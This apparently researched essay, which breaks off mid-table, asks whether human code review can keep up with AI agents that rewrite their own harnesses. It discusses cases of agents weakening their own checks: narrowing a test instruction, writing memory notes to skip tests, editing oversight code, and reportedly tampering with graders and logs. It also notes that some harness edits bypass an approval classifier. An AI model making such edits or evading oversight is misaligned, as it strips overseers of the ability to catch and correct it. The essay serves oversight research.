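# Can human code review keep up with AI agents that change their own scaffolding?

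## What an agent's harness is and how agents change it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, reading the results and deciding the next step. The model alone only turns text into more text. The harness, which many writers call scaffolding, is everything around the model that lets it act: its prompts, tools, memory, control flow, permissions and checks. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the software layer that turns a stateless model into an agent that can work on long tasks, and lists the coding tools Claude Code and Codex among its examples.

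A harness consists of ordinary text and code, and agents now write both well. So agents have begun to change their own harnesses, while the model's weights, the learned numbers inside it, stay the same. With this self-modification, anyone responsible for an agent needs to know whether people can review the changes well enough and fast enough, and whether a safety check from last month still applies to the agent running today.

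### A small coding agent and one change to it

For example, a team that runs an online shop might use one coding agent to fix bugs. The agent's harness fits in a few files. A prompt explains the job, and two tools let the agent edit files and run shell commands. A notes file serves as memory between jobs. A control rule stops the agent after 100 steps, a permission setting keeps it out of the payments code, and a final instruction has it run the whole test suite before reporting a bug as fixed.

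One day the agent proposes to change that final instruction:

```
- Before you finish, run the full test suite.
+ Before you finish, run the tests for the files you changed.
```

This is a diff, which shows the lines that a change removes and adds. The agent submits it as a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code after review. In a code review, someone other than the author reads the diff, asks questions, and then approves it or sends it back. Review is one kind of gate, meaning a check that a change must pass before it takes effect. An automatic test can also be a gate. A harness change is all the edits that go into a harness in one step, whoever wrote them, and this one is about as small as a harness change can be.

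The agent has a decent reason for this edit, since the full test suite takes forty minutes and most of it is unrelated to the bug. But a fix in one file can break another, and after this edit the agent will no longer notice when that happens. Nothing in the two lines looks wrong, so a reviewer catches the problem only by thinking about what the agent will do differently on its next hundred jobs.

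Suppose that in March the shop's security staff tested the agent on 200 sample bugs and reported that its fixes never broke the checkout page. This was an audit, an examination of an agent at one point in time that supports a claim about its safety or ability. The agent they audited ran the full test suite.

Edits like this matter because an agent's performance depends heavily on its harness. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, cite a sixfold gap on one benchmark between different harnesses around the same model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, draws on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent does at a command line. With the model fixed, scores still spread widely from harness to harness, by much more than the standard errors of most of the relevant entries. (The model still counts for a lot: the survey found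 no support for explaining the scores by the harness alone.)

The harness also holds many of the safety controls. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven jobs that a harness does, one of which covers sandboxes, permissions, approvals and logs. An agent that can write to all of its harness can also change these controls.

### The self-modification loop

Self-modification usually runs as a loop. The agent works through a set of tasks, the surrounding software collects the failures, and the agent proposes an edit to the harness. The edited version then works through tasks, and the result determines whether the edit stays. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version simple enough to follow from end to end.

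In the experiment, three language models, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5, each tried to improve their own harness. The experiment used 64 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, excluding those that need images or depend on unreliable websites, and split the 64 into two sets. Each model could study its failures on the held-in tasks, while the held-out tasks stayed hidden from it and served only as a test. The starting harness was a single file of about sixty lines, with a short prompt, tools for files and the shell, and one-sentence instructions on how to begin, check the work and recover from an error. The model could edit only that file. Its weights and the grader stayed fixed, so any change in scores must come from the harness or chance.

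Each round starts with the agent running through the tasks while the software records the messages, the tool calls and the grader's verdicts. The software then sorts the failures into groups, using a three-part label for each one: what the grader rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed to that, and the general habit behind the behaviour. Two failures go in the same group only if all three parts match. For example, two runs that both time out go in different groups if the agent was downloading something very large in one and repeating a broken command in the other, because no single edit would fix both.

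The same model, using its current harness, then reads a summary of the groups and writes several different edits. Each edit has to target one recurring failure and change only the part of the harness that it needs to. The model also writes down what each edit should achieve and what it might break. Each edit produces a candidate harness, which the software runs twice on every task in both sets.

The decision to keep or discard is arithmetic. Let Δ_in be the change in the number of passes on the held-in tasks and Δ_out the change on the held-out tasks. The software accepts an edit if

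Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_out) > 0.

An edit passes only if it raises at least one count and lowers neither. The software rejects and logs an edit that raises one count by ten but lowers the other by one. If several compatible edits pass in the same round, the software merges them and starts the next round from the merged harness, and no person approves an edit at any point.

The pass rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in per cent, rose for all three models:

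| Model | Held-in, before → after | Held-out, before → after | All 64 tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0 → 50.0 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 42.2 → 53.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1 → 36.0 | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.0 → 36.7 |
| GLM-5 | 47.7 → 57.0 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 46.1 → 57.0 |

The three models also improved on two other benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported bugs in real software) and AppWorld (errands across simulated apps). The gains varied a lot. GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, but only from 48.5% to 50.0% on the held-out part of SWE-bench Verified, or one more pass in 66 attempts.

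The edits behind these numbers are short and mostly in English. MiniMax's final harness for Terminal-Bench kept three edits. One is an instruction to create a first version of the required output early, one corrects how the agent labels images in tool calls, and one interrupts after 50 tool messages with a note that the agent seems to be stuck. Qwen's kept four, including a ban on more than three exploratory steps in a row without a change to a file or a firm conclusion. A person could read any of these edits in about a minute, but it is harder to judge from the text whether they are good ideas. Agents often fail Terminal-Bench tasks because they leave no output file, so a rule that hurries them along helps. In the shop's codebase, the same rule would push the agent into editing files before it had read enough of them. Zhang and colleagues warn that accepted edits may reflect the quirks of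 one benchmark.

### How much a passed test proves

The automatic gate in Self-Harness is also weaker than the table of scores suggests. The reported percentages fit 43 held-in and 21 held-out tasks. With two attempts per task, each candidate made 128 attempts, and one extra pass is enough for acceptance if the other results stay the same. A language model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so that extra pass can easily be due to chance, despite the repeated attempts.

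Wei and colleagues also point out that the held-out tasks stop being an independent test, even though the model never sees them, because they are used to screen edits round after round. Some of the surviving edits passed because they happened to suit these particular tasks. The held-out scores in the table come from the same tasks, so they are probably somewhat too high. Merging adds another gap, because the published algorithm makes the merged harness the current one without first testing the combined edits, which are measured only in the next round.

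They also work out what a strict gate would need. Suppose the system tries K candidates in each of T rounds, and tests them each time on m fresh tasks that no earlier step has used. Write d for the true change in the failure rate and d̂ for the measured one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every comparison satisfies

d ≤ d̂ + √(2 ln(KT/δ) / m),

and the gate should accept a candidate only when the right-hand side is below zero. Put in one candidate, one round and δ = 0.05, and a measured improvement of five percentage points needs about 2,400 fresh tasks. The formula covers the worst case, and a test fitted to the data could often manage with fewer. Still, 21 tasks are nowhere near enough for a gain of that size.

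Several of the Self-Harness gains are far too large to be luck, but passing such a gate is weak evidence that any single edit is good. The shop agent's edit would pass whenever the test tasks didn't include a fix that breaks a second file. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that, for higher-stakes changes, requiring only that the pass rate not fall is too weak a condition.

### From proofs to tests

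*Gödel Machines*, an older proposal by Schmidhuber, sets a much stricter condition for self-modification. It describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. The program searches for proofs starting from axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and its goal. Given such a proof, a human reviewer would have little left to check except whether the axioms and the goal were right.

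In practice, nobody can supply proofs like that for a language-model agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that whether a new tool helps depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and that a tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. They use benchmark tests instead. Their agent rewrites its own Python code, and a new version joins an archive if it still runs and can still edit code. A version that scores lower than its parent can also join, because a later version might build on it. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. The researchers monitored the scores and code changes and kept a full family tree of versions, but the loop did not require their approval to continue.

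The other systems differ mainly in how much they let the agent edit. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) lets the agent edit its whole codebase, including the oversight mechanisms. One of these is a language model that checks on the agent every 30 seconds by default and can cancel a run that has gone off course. The best-scoring version so far writes the next one. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 17% to 53%, but it fell from 44% at version 12 to 27% at version 13 before reaching 53% at version 14. The drop was harmless in the laboratory, but a company that deployed every new version would have noticed it.

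In Meta-Harness, a coding agent rewrites another model's harness. This is not strictly self-modification, but a reviewer faces the same kind of diff. Lee and colleagues report that a typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds, and that in their most demanding setting the coding agent read a median of 82 files per round before proposing anything. A reviewer who wanted to check the agent's reasons as well as its code would have to read much more than the diff.

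In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also make the part of the program that writes the edits editable. The researchers ran the system in sandboxes, kept human oversight throughout, and released logs that include every diff. They warn that such systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret".

| System | Who writes the edits | What the edits may touch | What decides which versions live on |
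|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Harness | The model inside the harness | Declared parts of one harness file | More passes on at least one task set, fewer on neither |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | The best version so far | Its whole codebase | A combined score for accuracy, cost and time |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A version drawn from the archive | Its own code, but not the outer search loop | It must run and still edit code; high scorers reproduce more |
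| Meta-Harness | A separate coding agent | The harness program of another model | Scores on the search tasks |
| Hyperagents | A version drawn from the archive | The code that does tasks and the code that writes edits | It must run; high scorers reproduce more |

None of the five published loops has a step where a person approves an edit. People instead decide which tasks count, what the agent can reach, and where the grader is located. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue that graders and logs should always be kept in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, because agents have tampered with both.

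### Research loops and company codebases

A research loop can run without human approval because a bad version does little harm. The loop works on practice tasks in a sandbox, and the researchers still have the earlier versions if it fails. Companies, by contrast, usually keep the harness in a shared repository with the rest of their code, where an agent submits its edit as a pull request, automatic tests run, and a person reads the diff and merges or declines it. Wei and colleagues count both as the same process. Under their definition, a system must use feedback from its own runs, keep accepted changes for later runs, and remain able to make more changes. Human approval may be part of how it accepts a change.

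Company harnesses are also far bigger than the research ones. Shah and Kathrotia put production harnesses at tens of thousands of lines, while Self-Harness started from about sixty. At that size, edits that look fine on their own can conflict. In their example, a new filter shortens tool output and removes the error trace that a new check needs to read. A reviewer who sees only the filter's diff can't know about the check.

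Some harness changes never become pull requests, so a team can read every pull request carefully and still miss them. Suppose the shop's agent writes in its notes file that the login tests are slow and best skipped, and then reads that note at the start of every later job. The note has changed the harness, but nobody received a diff. Wei and colleagues don't count adding lines to a log as revising the harness, but they say that learning a procedure that later runs reuse can revise it. They warn that temporary workarounds may become standing rules this way.

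### What it means to keep up

Human review can fall behind in more than one way, so "keeping up" needs three separate tests: capacity, detection and currency.

Review capacity is whether reviewers have enough hours to read the changes that arrive. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 versions in about two weeks, or fewer than six a day, so a couple of reviewers could at least have opened them all. Ten such loops running in parallel would produce nearly sixty a day. These counts don't reflect how long each diff is or how much a reviewer must know to follow it.

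A team with plenty of time can still fail at detection, which means catching the harmful changes among those it reads. The detection rate is the share of faulty changes that a reviewer catches. It means little without the false alarm rate, the share of sound changes that the reviewer wrongly flags, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless. The shop agent's two-line edit is a detection problem because any reviewer has time to read it, but many would still approve it.

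Currency is whether earlier conclusions about the agent as a whole still hold. Suppose that by June the shop has merged forty harness changes since the March audit, all of them reasonable and all read by a competent person. Nobody has shown whether the audit's claim about the checkout page is still true. Small losses can also add up without any reviewer making a mistake. Wei and colleagues show that if each change may worsen results on old tasks by a small amount, the total loss can be as large as the sum of those amounts. At half a percentage point per change, forty changes could lower the agent's results by twenty points on the same tasks that the security staff tested.

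## How change size and reading speed affect what reviewers find

Engineers have studied code review since the 1970s, almost always with code written by people. That work is the best guide to how much a careful reviewer can read in an hour and how much they will miss, but its quality is uneven. In a few studies, researchers planted faults in code and counted the reviewers who found them. Most of the others compare records from companies or open-source projects, where teams that review carefully tend to do other work carefully too, so the effect of review is hard to isolate. The best-known limits on change size and reading speed come from a company that sells review software.

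### The cost of a thorough inspection

Formal inspection is the slow, labor-intensive way to review code. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how teams at IBM did it. Four people take part, including the programmer who wrote the code and someone who tests it. Each first studies the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour. Then they meet, and one person talks the others through every piece of logic and every branch, at about 150 lines an hour. The team notes each error without discussing how to fix it. Sessions last two hours at most, because teams find fewer errors after that, and a team can hold two a day.

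For 1,000 lines, each person therefore spends eight hours preparing and nearly seven in meetings. The team spends about 59 hours in total before anyone fixes anything, and each person's overall pace is 68 lines an hour. Fagan meant these rates for systems programming, such as work on an operating system, and called them conservative. When the insurer Aetna inspected a business application, its inspectors covered 709 lines an hour in preparation and 539 in meetings.

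The most impressive detection rate in this literature comes from the same Aetna program. Inspections found 82% of all the errors that came to light between design and the end of the first six months of use, and unit tests found the rest. But this was one program of 4,439 statements, and the 82% covers inspections of both design and code by teams of three to five. The total also excludes any error that nobody ran into within those six months. The team inspected four times as fast as Fagan recommended for systems code, which doesn't fit the view that reviewers find more when they read slowly. The program may have been easy, or having several people read the same lines may have made up for the speed, but one program isn't enough to settle the question.

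Most companies now use a much lighter process, in which one colleague reads the diff on a screen and types comments. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues studied this practice at Google using interviews, a survey and the logs of nine million reviewed changes. The median change had 24 lines, the median review took less than four hours, and fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer. The four hours include waiting time, so they don't show how fast reviewers read. At 200 lines an hour, reading 24 lines would take about seven minutes.

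### Reading speed

Kemerer and Paulk (2009) provide the best support for the figure of 200 lines an hour in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from the Personal Software Process, a method in which developers review their own code and log every defect. Review speed significantly affected the share of defects removed, even after controlling for developer ability. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects.

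That speed was already the recommended limit. The developers weren't assigned fixed speeds, so the result is a correlation, though a better-controlled one than most. They were also reading code they had just written. Someone who reviews an agent's change starts without knowing the code and probably needs more time to get the same result.

Many teams use a different set of limits, reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at once, at no more than 500 lines an hour, for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. These limits come from the vendor SmartBear's study of one team at Cisco, which the firm summarised in CM Crossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever*. Over ten months, 50 developers put every change through SmartBear's own review tool, producing 2,500 reviews that covered 3.2 million lines. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley's discussion of the original chapter,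 explains that the analysts didn't fully trust the defect records in the tool, so they drew 300 reviews at random and counted defects from the discussions. The average was 32 defects per 1,000 lines, and reviewers found none in 61% of the reviews. When reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, the density of defects they found was below average in 87% of cases.

The Cisco study measured defects found per line. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the share that reviewers caught can't be calculated. A review that found nothing may have been careless, or the code may have been good. SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* nevertheless gives a figure of "70-90% defect discovery" for 200 to 400 lines read over 60 to 90 minutes, with no data to support it. The Cisco study can't support it either, and a team shouldn't use it for planning.

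### Why small changes can look better reviewed

In the Cisco data, reviews of fewer than 200 lines often had several times the average density of defects. Many people conclude that small changes get better reviews, and they may well be right, but several other causes would produce the same pattern.

A single remark on a ten-line change gives a density of 100 defects per 1,000 lines, while a 1,000-line change needs 100 remarks to reach the same density. Very high densities will therefore appear almost only among small changes, even if reviewers treat every line alike.

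Large and small changes also tend to contain different things. A large change may consist mostly of moved files, renames or generated code, with few faults per line to find, while a small one is often a fix to tricky logic. A programmer who splits up the work may also be more careful in other ways, or write a better description for the reviewer.

The link between review speed and defect density has a similar problem, because defects can themselves slow a review down. The Cisco reviewers found defects at a fairly steady rate of around 15 an hour, whatever the size of the change. That is about four minutes per defect, including the time to understand the problem and write it down. Code with few defects is therefore quicker to review, so part of the difference in defects found between slow and fast reviews may come from the code rather than the reading speed.

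Even if reviewers find defects at a steady rate of about 15 an hour, those who stop after an hour will miss more in a longer diff that contains more defects. On this reading, reviewers miss more in large changes mainly because they run out of time. A reviewer who spent ten times as long on a 2,000-line change as on a 200-line one might do nearly as well per line, but that would take unusual patience, and attention fades over a long session.

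Line count is an especially poor guide to how long a reviewer should spend on a harness change. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would finish the shop agent's two-line edit to its testing instruction in 36 seconds. The Cisco chapter recommends at least five minutes even for a single line, and an edit that affects every later job should get more time than that.

In about 15% of the reviews in the Cisco study, the author had annotated the change for the reviewer beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes. SmartBear concluded that authors had spotted their own mistakes while writing the notes. After reading a sample of 300 such reviews, it reported that the reviewers were still arguing and looking at other parts of the code. Conley suspected instead that reviewers become less inclined to disagree when they are guided through the code. SmartBear didn't publish a count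 of the defects reviewers found in the annotated lines, which would have helped to decide between the two theories. A coding agent can attach a fluent explanation to every pull request, so a reviewer would do well to read the diff first.

### What reviewers mostly comment on

A count of defects is also not very informative unless it separates bugs from matters of style and structure. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) sorted 388 findings from nine reviews they observed at a company that makes engineering software, and 371 findings from 23 reviews by students. With false positives removed, 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students' were what the paper calls evolvability defects, such as unclear names, missing comments, duplicated code, and functions in the wrong place. These make later work harder, but the program still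 does what it should. Only about a fifth of the company's findings were functional defects, which can make the program fail.

They also cite an earlier study by Siy and Votta, which found a similar split in 130 inspection sessions. In that study, 18% of the findings were functional defects, 60% concerned evolvability and 22% were false positives.

The proportion seems to be about the same at Microsoft, where only about 15% of review comments point to a possible defect, according to *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015). The paper argues from experience and data there that reviews often miss the functional problems that should block a change. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* correctly objects that the 15% figure doesn't measure what share of bugs reviewers find. For example, a reviewer who points out both bugs in a change and also leaves twelve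 comments about names and layout has caught every bug, though only 14% of the comments concern bugs.

The mix of findings also depends on what testing was done before the review. In both groups that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, developers had tested their code first, which removes functional defects but doesn't tidy the code. The low share of bugs among the comments therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are bad at finding bugs, but it does show that comments are a poor measure of safety. A long comment thread on a harness change may contain nothing about how the agent's behavior will change.

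*The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) cites work by Bacchelli and Bird at Microsoft, where improving the quality of changes was one of the main motives for review. Developers there complained that reviews often focused on minor logic errors and overlooked deeper design questions.

The detection rates also depend on what counts as a defect. Under the guide to the Personal Software Process, which Mäntylä and Lassenius quote, every change the developer makes to the program counts as a defect. The "more than half" of defects that Kemerer and Paulk report were found at careful speeds may therefore include many small slips that a compiler or a first test would have caught anyway.

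### Experiments with planted faults

When researchers don't know how many faults the code contains, they can plant one and count the reviewers who miss it. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers did not tell them beforehand that the study was about security.

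Each reviewer was randomly assigned one of two versions of the code, each with a different security flaw. One version put outside text straight into a database query, so an attacker could insert a query of their own. This is SQL injection, a textbook flaw that many programmers recognise on sight. The other version accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. Both flaws come from a missing check on input, and the diff contained everything reviewers needed to see. Each version also had an ordinary bug, a corner case that the code handled wrongly.

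Of the reviewers who got the SQL injection, 65% found it. Only 21% found the missing limit (14 of 66, although the paper's text gives 18%), and 52% found the ordinary bug.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 of 28 found the SQL injection, but only seven of 52 found the missing limit. Even after the warning, two thirds of the people given the less familiar flaw never found it. Several of them found the ordinary bug and mistook it for the vulnerability.

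This result matters for harness changes because the shop agent's edit resembles the missing limit much more than the SQL injection. The edit removes a check, and what remains looks normal. A reviewer has no dangerous-looking line to spot and must work out what should be there.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a bug's position in the diff affects whether reviewers find it. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. The 106 participants reviewed a change of five short files, with one bug in the first file and another in the last. For about half of the participants, the researchers renamed those two files so that they swapped places.

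One bug was a corner case in a discount rule. Under the documented rule, customers at levels 2 to 4 should have received a discount, but the code tested for levels greater than 2, so customers at level 2 got none. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made orders to the UK fall through to the wrong shipping price.

| Study | Planted fault | Position | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
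| Braz and colleagues | SQL injection | – | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Braz and colleagues | Missing limit on a quantity | – | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Braz and colleagues | Corner case | – | 76 of 146 (52%) |
| Fregnan and colleagues | Corner case | First file | 34 of 56 (61%) |
| Fregnan and colleagues | Corner case | Last file | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Fregnan and colleagues | Missing "break" | First file | 26 of 50 (52%) |
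| Fregnan and colleagues | Missing "break" | Last file | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Moving the corner case from the first file to the last cut its detection rate from 61% to 36%. Detection of the missing "break" also fell, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Nearly three quarters of them thought the position of the corner case had made no difference. The change had only five files of about fifty lines each, which most teams would call small.

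Fregnan and colleagues also looked at 219,476 pull requests from 138 open-source Java projects and found that files later in the order received fewer comments, even after accounting for their length and whether they were tests. But comments measure activity, which *Does Order Matter?* (2026) warns is not the same as effectiveness, so the experiment is stronger evidence. A team can easily act on it by opening the permission settings and tests first, regardless of alphabetical order.

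A reviewer can find some faults only by connecting lines that are far apart. The output filter in the previous section, which breaks a check elsewhere in the harness, is an example. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Baum and others on these "delocalized" defects. Reviewers with a larger working memory, which holds information during a task, were better at finding them, while working memory was only weakly associated with finding other defects. This result is also a correlation, because researchers can't assign working memory at random, but it fits the common experience of losing track in a long diff.

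The advice to keep changes small works well when a large change can be split into unrelated parts. But if the filter and the check arrive in separate pull requests, perhaps with different reviewers, no one sees them together.

All these experiments probably make ordinary review look better than it is in one respect and worse in another. Fregnan and colleagues excluded people who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes, and busy teams have plenty of such reviewers. But the participants had never seen the code before, and a colleague who knew the program might have done better. The experiments also gave every reviewer a faulty change, so they did not measure the false alarm rate, which is how often the same people would wrongly reject a sound change.

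### Reviewed code and later bugs

If review catches only about half of the faults, reviewed software should still have many bugs. McIntosh and colleagues checked this in four releases of three large open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. For each component, they compared the share of changes that had been reviewed with the number of bugs fixed in the six months after release, controlling for factors such as size and earlier bugs.

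Components with more reviewed changes tended to have fewer bugs, but the link was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0.0, 87% of the components with bugs had every change reviewed, compared with about 90% of all components, so full coverage barely distinguished the buggy components from the rest. The gap was wider in Qt 5.1.0, where the figures were 70% and 88%.

How changes were reviewed also seems to have mattered. Among fully reviewed components, those with more changes approved without discussion had more bugs in all three releases with enough data. Hasty approval, at more than 200 lines an hour, was associated with more bugs only in Qt 5.1.0. The measure of haste was crude because it used the time between submission and approval, so a reviewer who waited two days and then skimmed the change for a minute would not count as hasty.

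These findings are also correlations, and a neglected component may get both poor reviews and poor code. But they suggest that requiring approval for every harness change will achieve little if reviewers approve without commenting.

### Thirty minutes for 200 lines and for 2,000

Suppose the shop's agent proposes two harness changes: a 200-line change that adds a tool, and a 2,000-line change that reworks the agent's memory and control flow. One person reading 200 lines an hour needs one hour for the small change and ten for the large one. At 100 lines an hour, which is closer to Fagan's rates, the times double. If the reviewer reads for at most four hours a day, the large change takes between two and a half and five working days. A full Fagan-style inspection by four people would take about 12 person-hours for the small change and 117 for the large one.

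In practice, a reviewer may well give both changes the same half hour between two meetings. A simple model shows what that costs. Let p be the chance of spotting a fault in lines that the reviewer reads carefully, r the careful reading rate, t the time available and L the length of the change. If the fault is equally likely to be anywhere, and the reviewer misses it in any line not read carefully, then

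chance of catching it = p × min(1, r × t / L).

With p at 50% and r at 200 lines an hour, half an hour covers 100 lines.

| | 200-line change | 2,000-line change |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed at 200 lines an hour | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Time needed at 100 lines an hour | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Speed needed to finish in 30 minutes | 400 lines an hour | 4,000 lines an hour |
| Share read carefully in 30 minutes | 50% | 5% |
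| Chance of catching one fault in 30 minutes | 25% | 2.5% |
| Chance with enough time | 50% | 50% |

The short review loses half its value on the small change and nearly all of it on the large one. The reviewer could instead rush through everything at 4,000 lines an hour, but SmartBear believes that above 1,000 lines an hour a reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all.

The model's estimate of what reviewers find is too low for a reviewer who can guess where the trouble is and starts there. It is probably too high for a large change reviewed with enough time, because the model leaves out tiredness and faults that span several files. Correcting for these could change the 2.5% figure quite a bit, but a reviewer would have to guess very well for half an hour to be enough for 2,000 lines.

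### Reading and detection rates to plan with

A reading rate of 100 to 200 lines an hour is defensible for a harness change that could affect safety. Fagan's rates for systems code and Kemerer and Paulk's results both support this range, using different kinds of data. Rates of 300 to 500 lines an hour may be adequate for routine code that the reviewer knows well, but they rest mainly on a vendor's study that did not measure what reviewers missed. For a change to a prompt or a permission, the number of lines is nearly useless for setting review time, so the reviewer needs a minimum time instead.

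One person who reads the whole of a short change finds somewhere between 20% and 65% of the faults in it. This range comes from the experiments with planted faults, the only studies here in which the researchers knew what there was to find. The rate for ordinary bugs in plain view is around the middle of the range. A second reader who works separately would raise 20% to 36% and 65% to 88%, but would double the effort. A team with enough time may do better than one person, as Fagan's 82% suggests, but that figure comes from a single program.

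All these figures come from program code, mostly in Java. A prompt may well be harder to review because it has no exact meaning to check against. For an edit like the shop agent's, where the fault is a missing safeguard, a cautious planner would use the bottom of the range, about one in five.

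## How attention falls when most changes are harmless

In the experiments with planted faults, every reviewer received a faulty change, but in ordinary review most changes are harmless. If one harness change in a hundred is harmful, a reviewer reads 99 sound ones for each harmful one, and on most days there is nothing to find. People in that position miss a lot, even when they have time to look properly. A large 2026 experiment measured this in a very small kind of review, in which a developer approves an agent's commands one at a time.

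### One dangerous command among routine ones

The coding agent Claude Code used to stop before many of its commands and ask the user to allow or refuse them. Its maker, Anthropic, worried that people stop paying attention to what they approve, which its engineers call "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026 the company began replacing these prompts, by default, with a classifier, a model that allows safe commands and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the decision.

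A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of the harmless one in a routine permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

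The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

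Adding a tester behind the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, well below their overall rate, so those commands seem to have been hard for people too.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, though, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who clicks through prompts quickly is more likely to reach the fiftieth, which could explain part of the drop.

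Anthropic's usage data point the same way but are weaker evidence. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe, so the figure alone says little about attention. It is more worrying next to the experiment. If people refuse 3% of everyday prompts, then refusing 5% of clearly dangerous ones is only slightly better than refusing at random. (The comparison is rough, because Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers themselves.)

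Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work, so they evidently read them. But a user can reject a plan simply because it isn't what they wanted, and bad plans are probably much more common than dangerous commands. Attention therefore explains only part of the gap between the 39% rejection rate for plans and the 3% rate for commands.

### How far the result applies to reading diffs

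A permission prompt interrupts someone who is trying to do something else, whereas a reviewer opens a pull request in order to review it, can spend an hour on it, and puts their name on the approval. These differences should help the reviewer, so 13.6% would be a poor estimate of the share of harmful diffs a reviewer catches.

The testers also had little at stake, since the code and data weren't theirs. A developer would presumably look harder at a command that could delete their own database. But the testers knew that someone was watching, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic's data suggest that manual approval provides little protection in real use too. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is limited,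 though, because users had mostly chosen their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Anthropic was also justifying a product change. A different set of dangerous commands could have given different results for both people and the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, found that the classifier misses considerably more when it is unclear what the user has authorised. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier.

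Diffs are harder to review than prompts in one respect, because the dangerous command was visible on the screen and the problem with the shop agent's edit to its testing instruction was not. Such an edit might also bypass the classifier. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval systems for coding agents, notes that file operations which Claude Code already allows inside its working directory skip the classifier. If the shop keeps the agent's prompt file there, the edit could go through without a check.

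So the exact percentages don't transfer. But decades of experiments unconnected to AI companies give much broader support to the general pattern that people miss harmful items among many harmless ones.

### Why people miss rare things

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a search task a little like airport baggage screening. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) reports those results and repeats the finding with a search for tools among toys, fruit and other objects. Wolfe describes a later version, which used guns and knives in luggage X-rays, in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*.

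The most realistic test took place in a hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Later, six of them read all 100 in one sitting, knowing it was a study.

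| Search task | Missed when half the items had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
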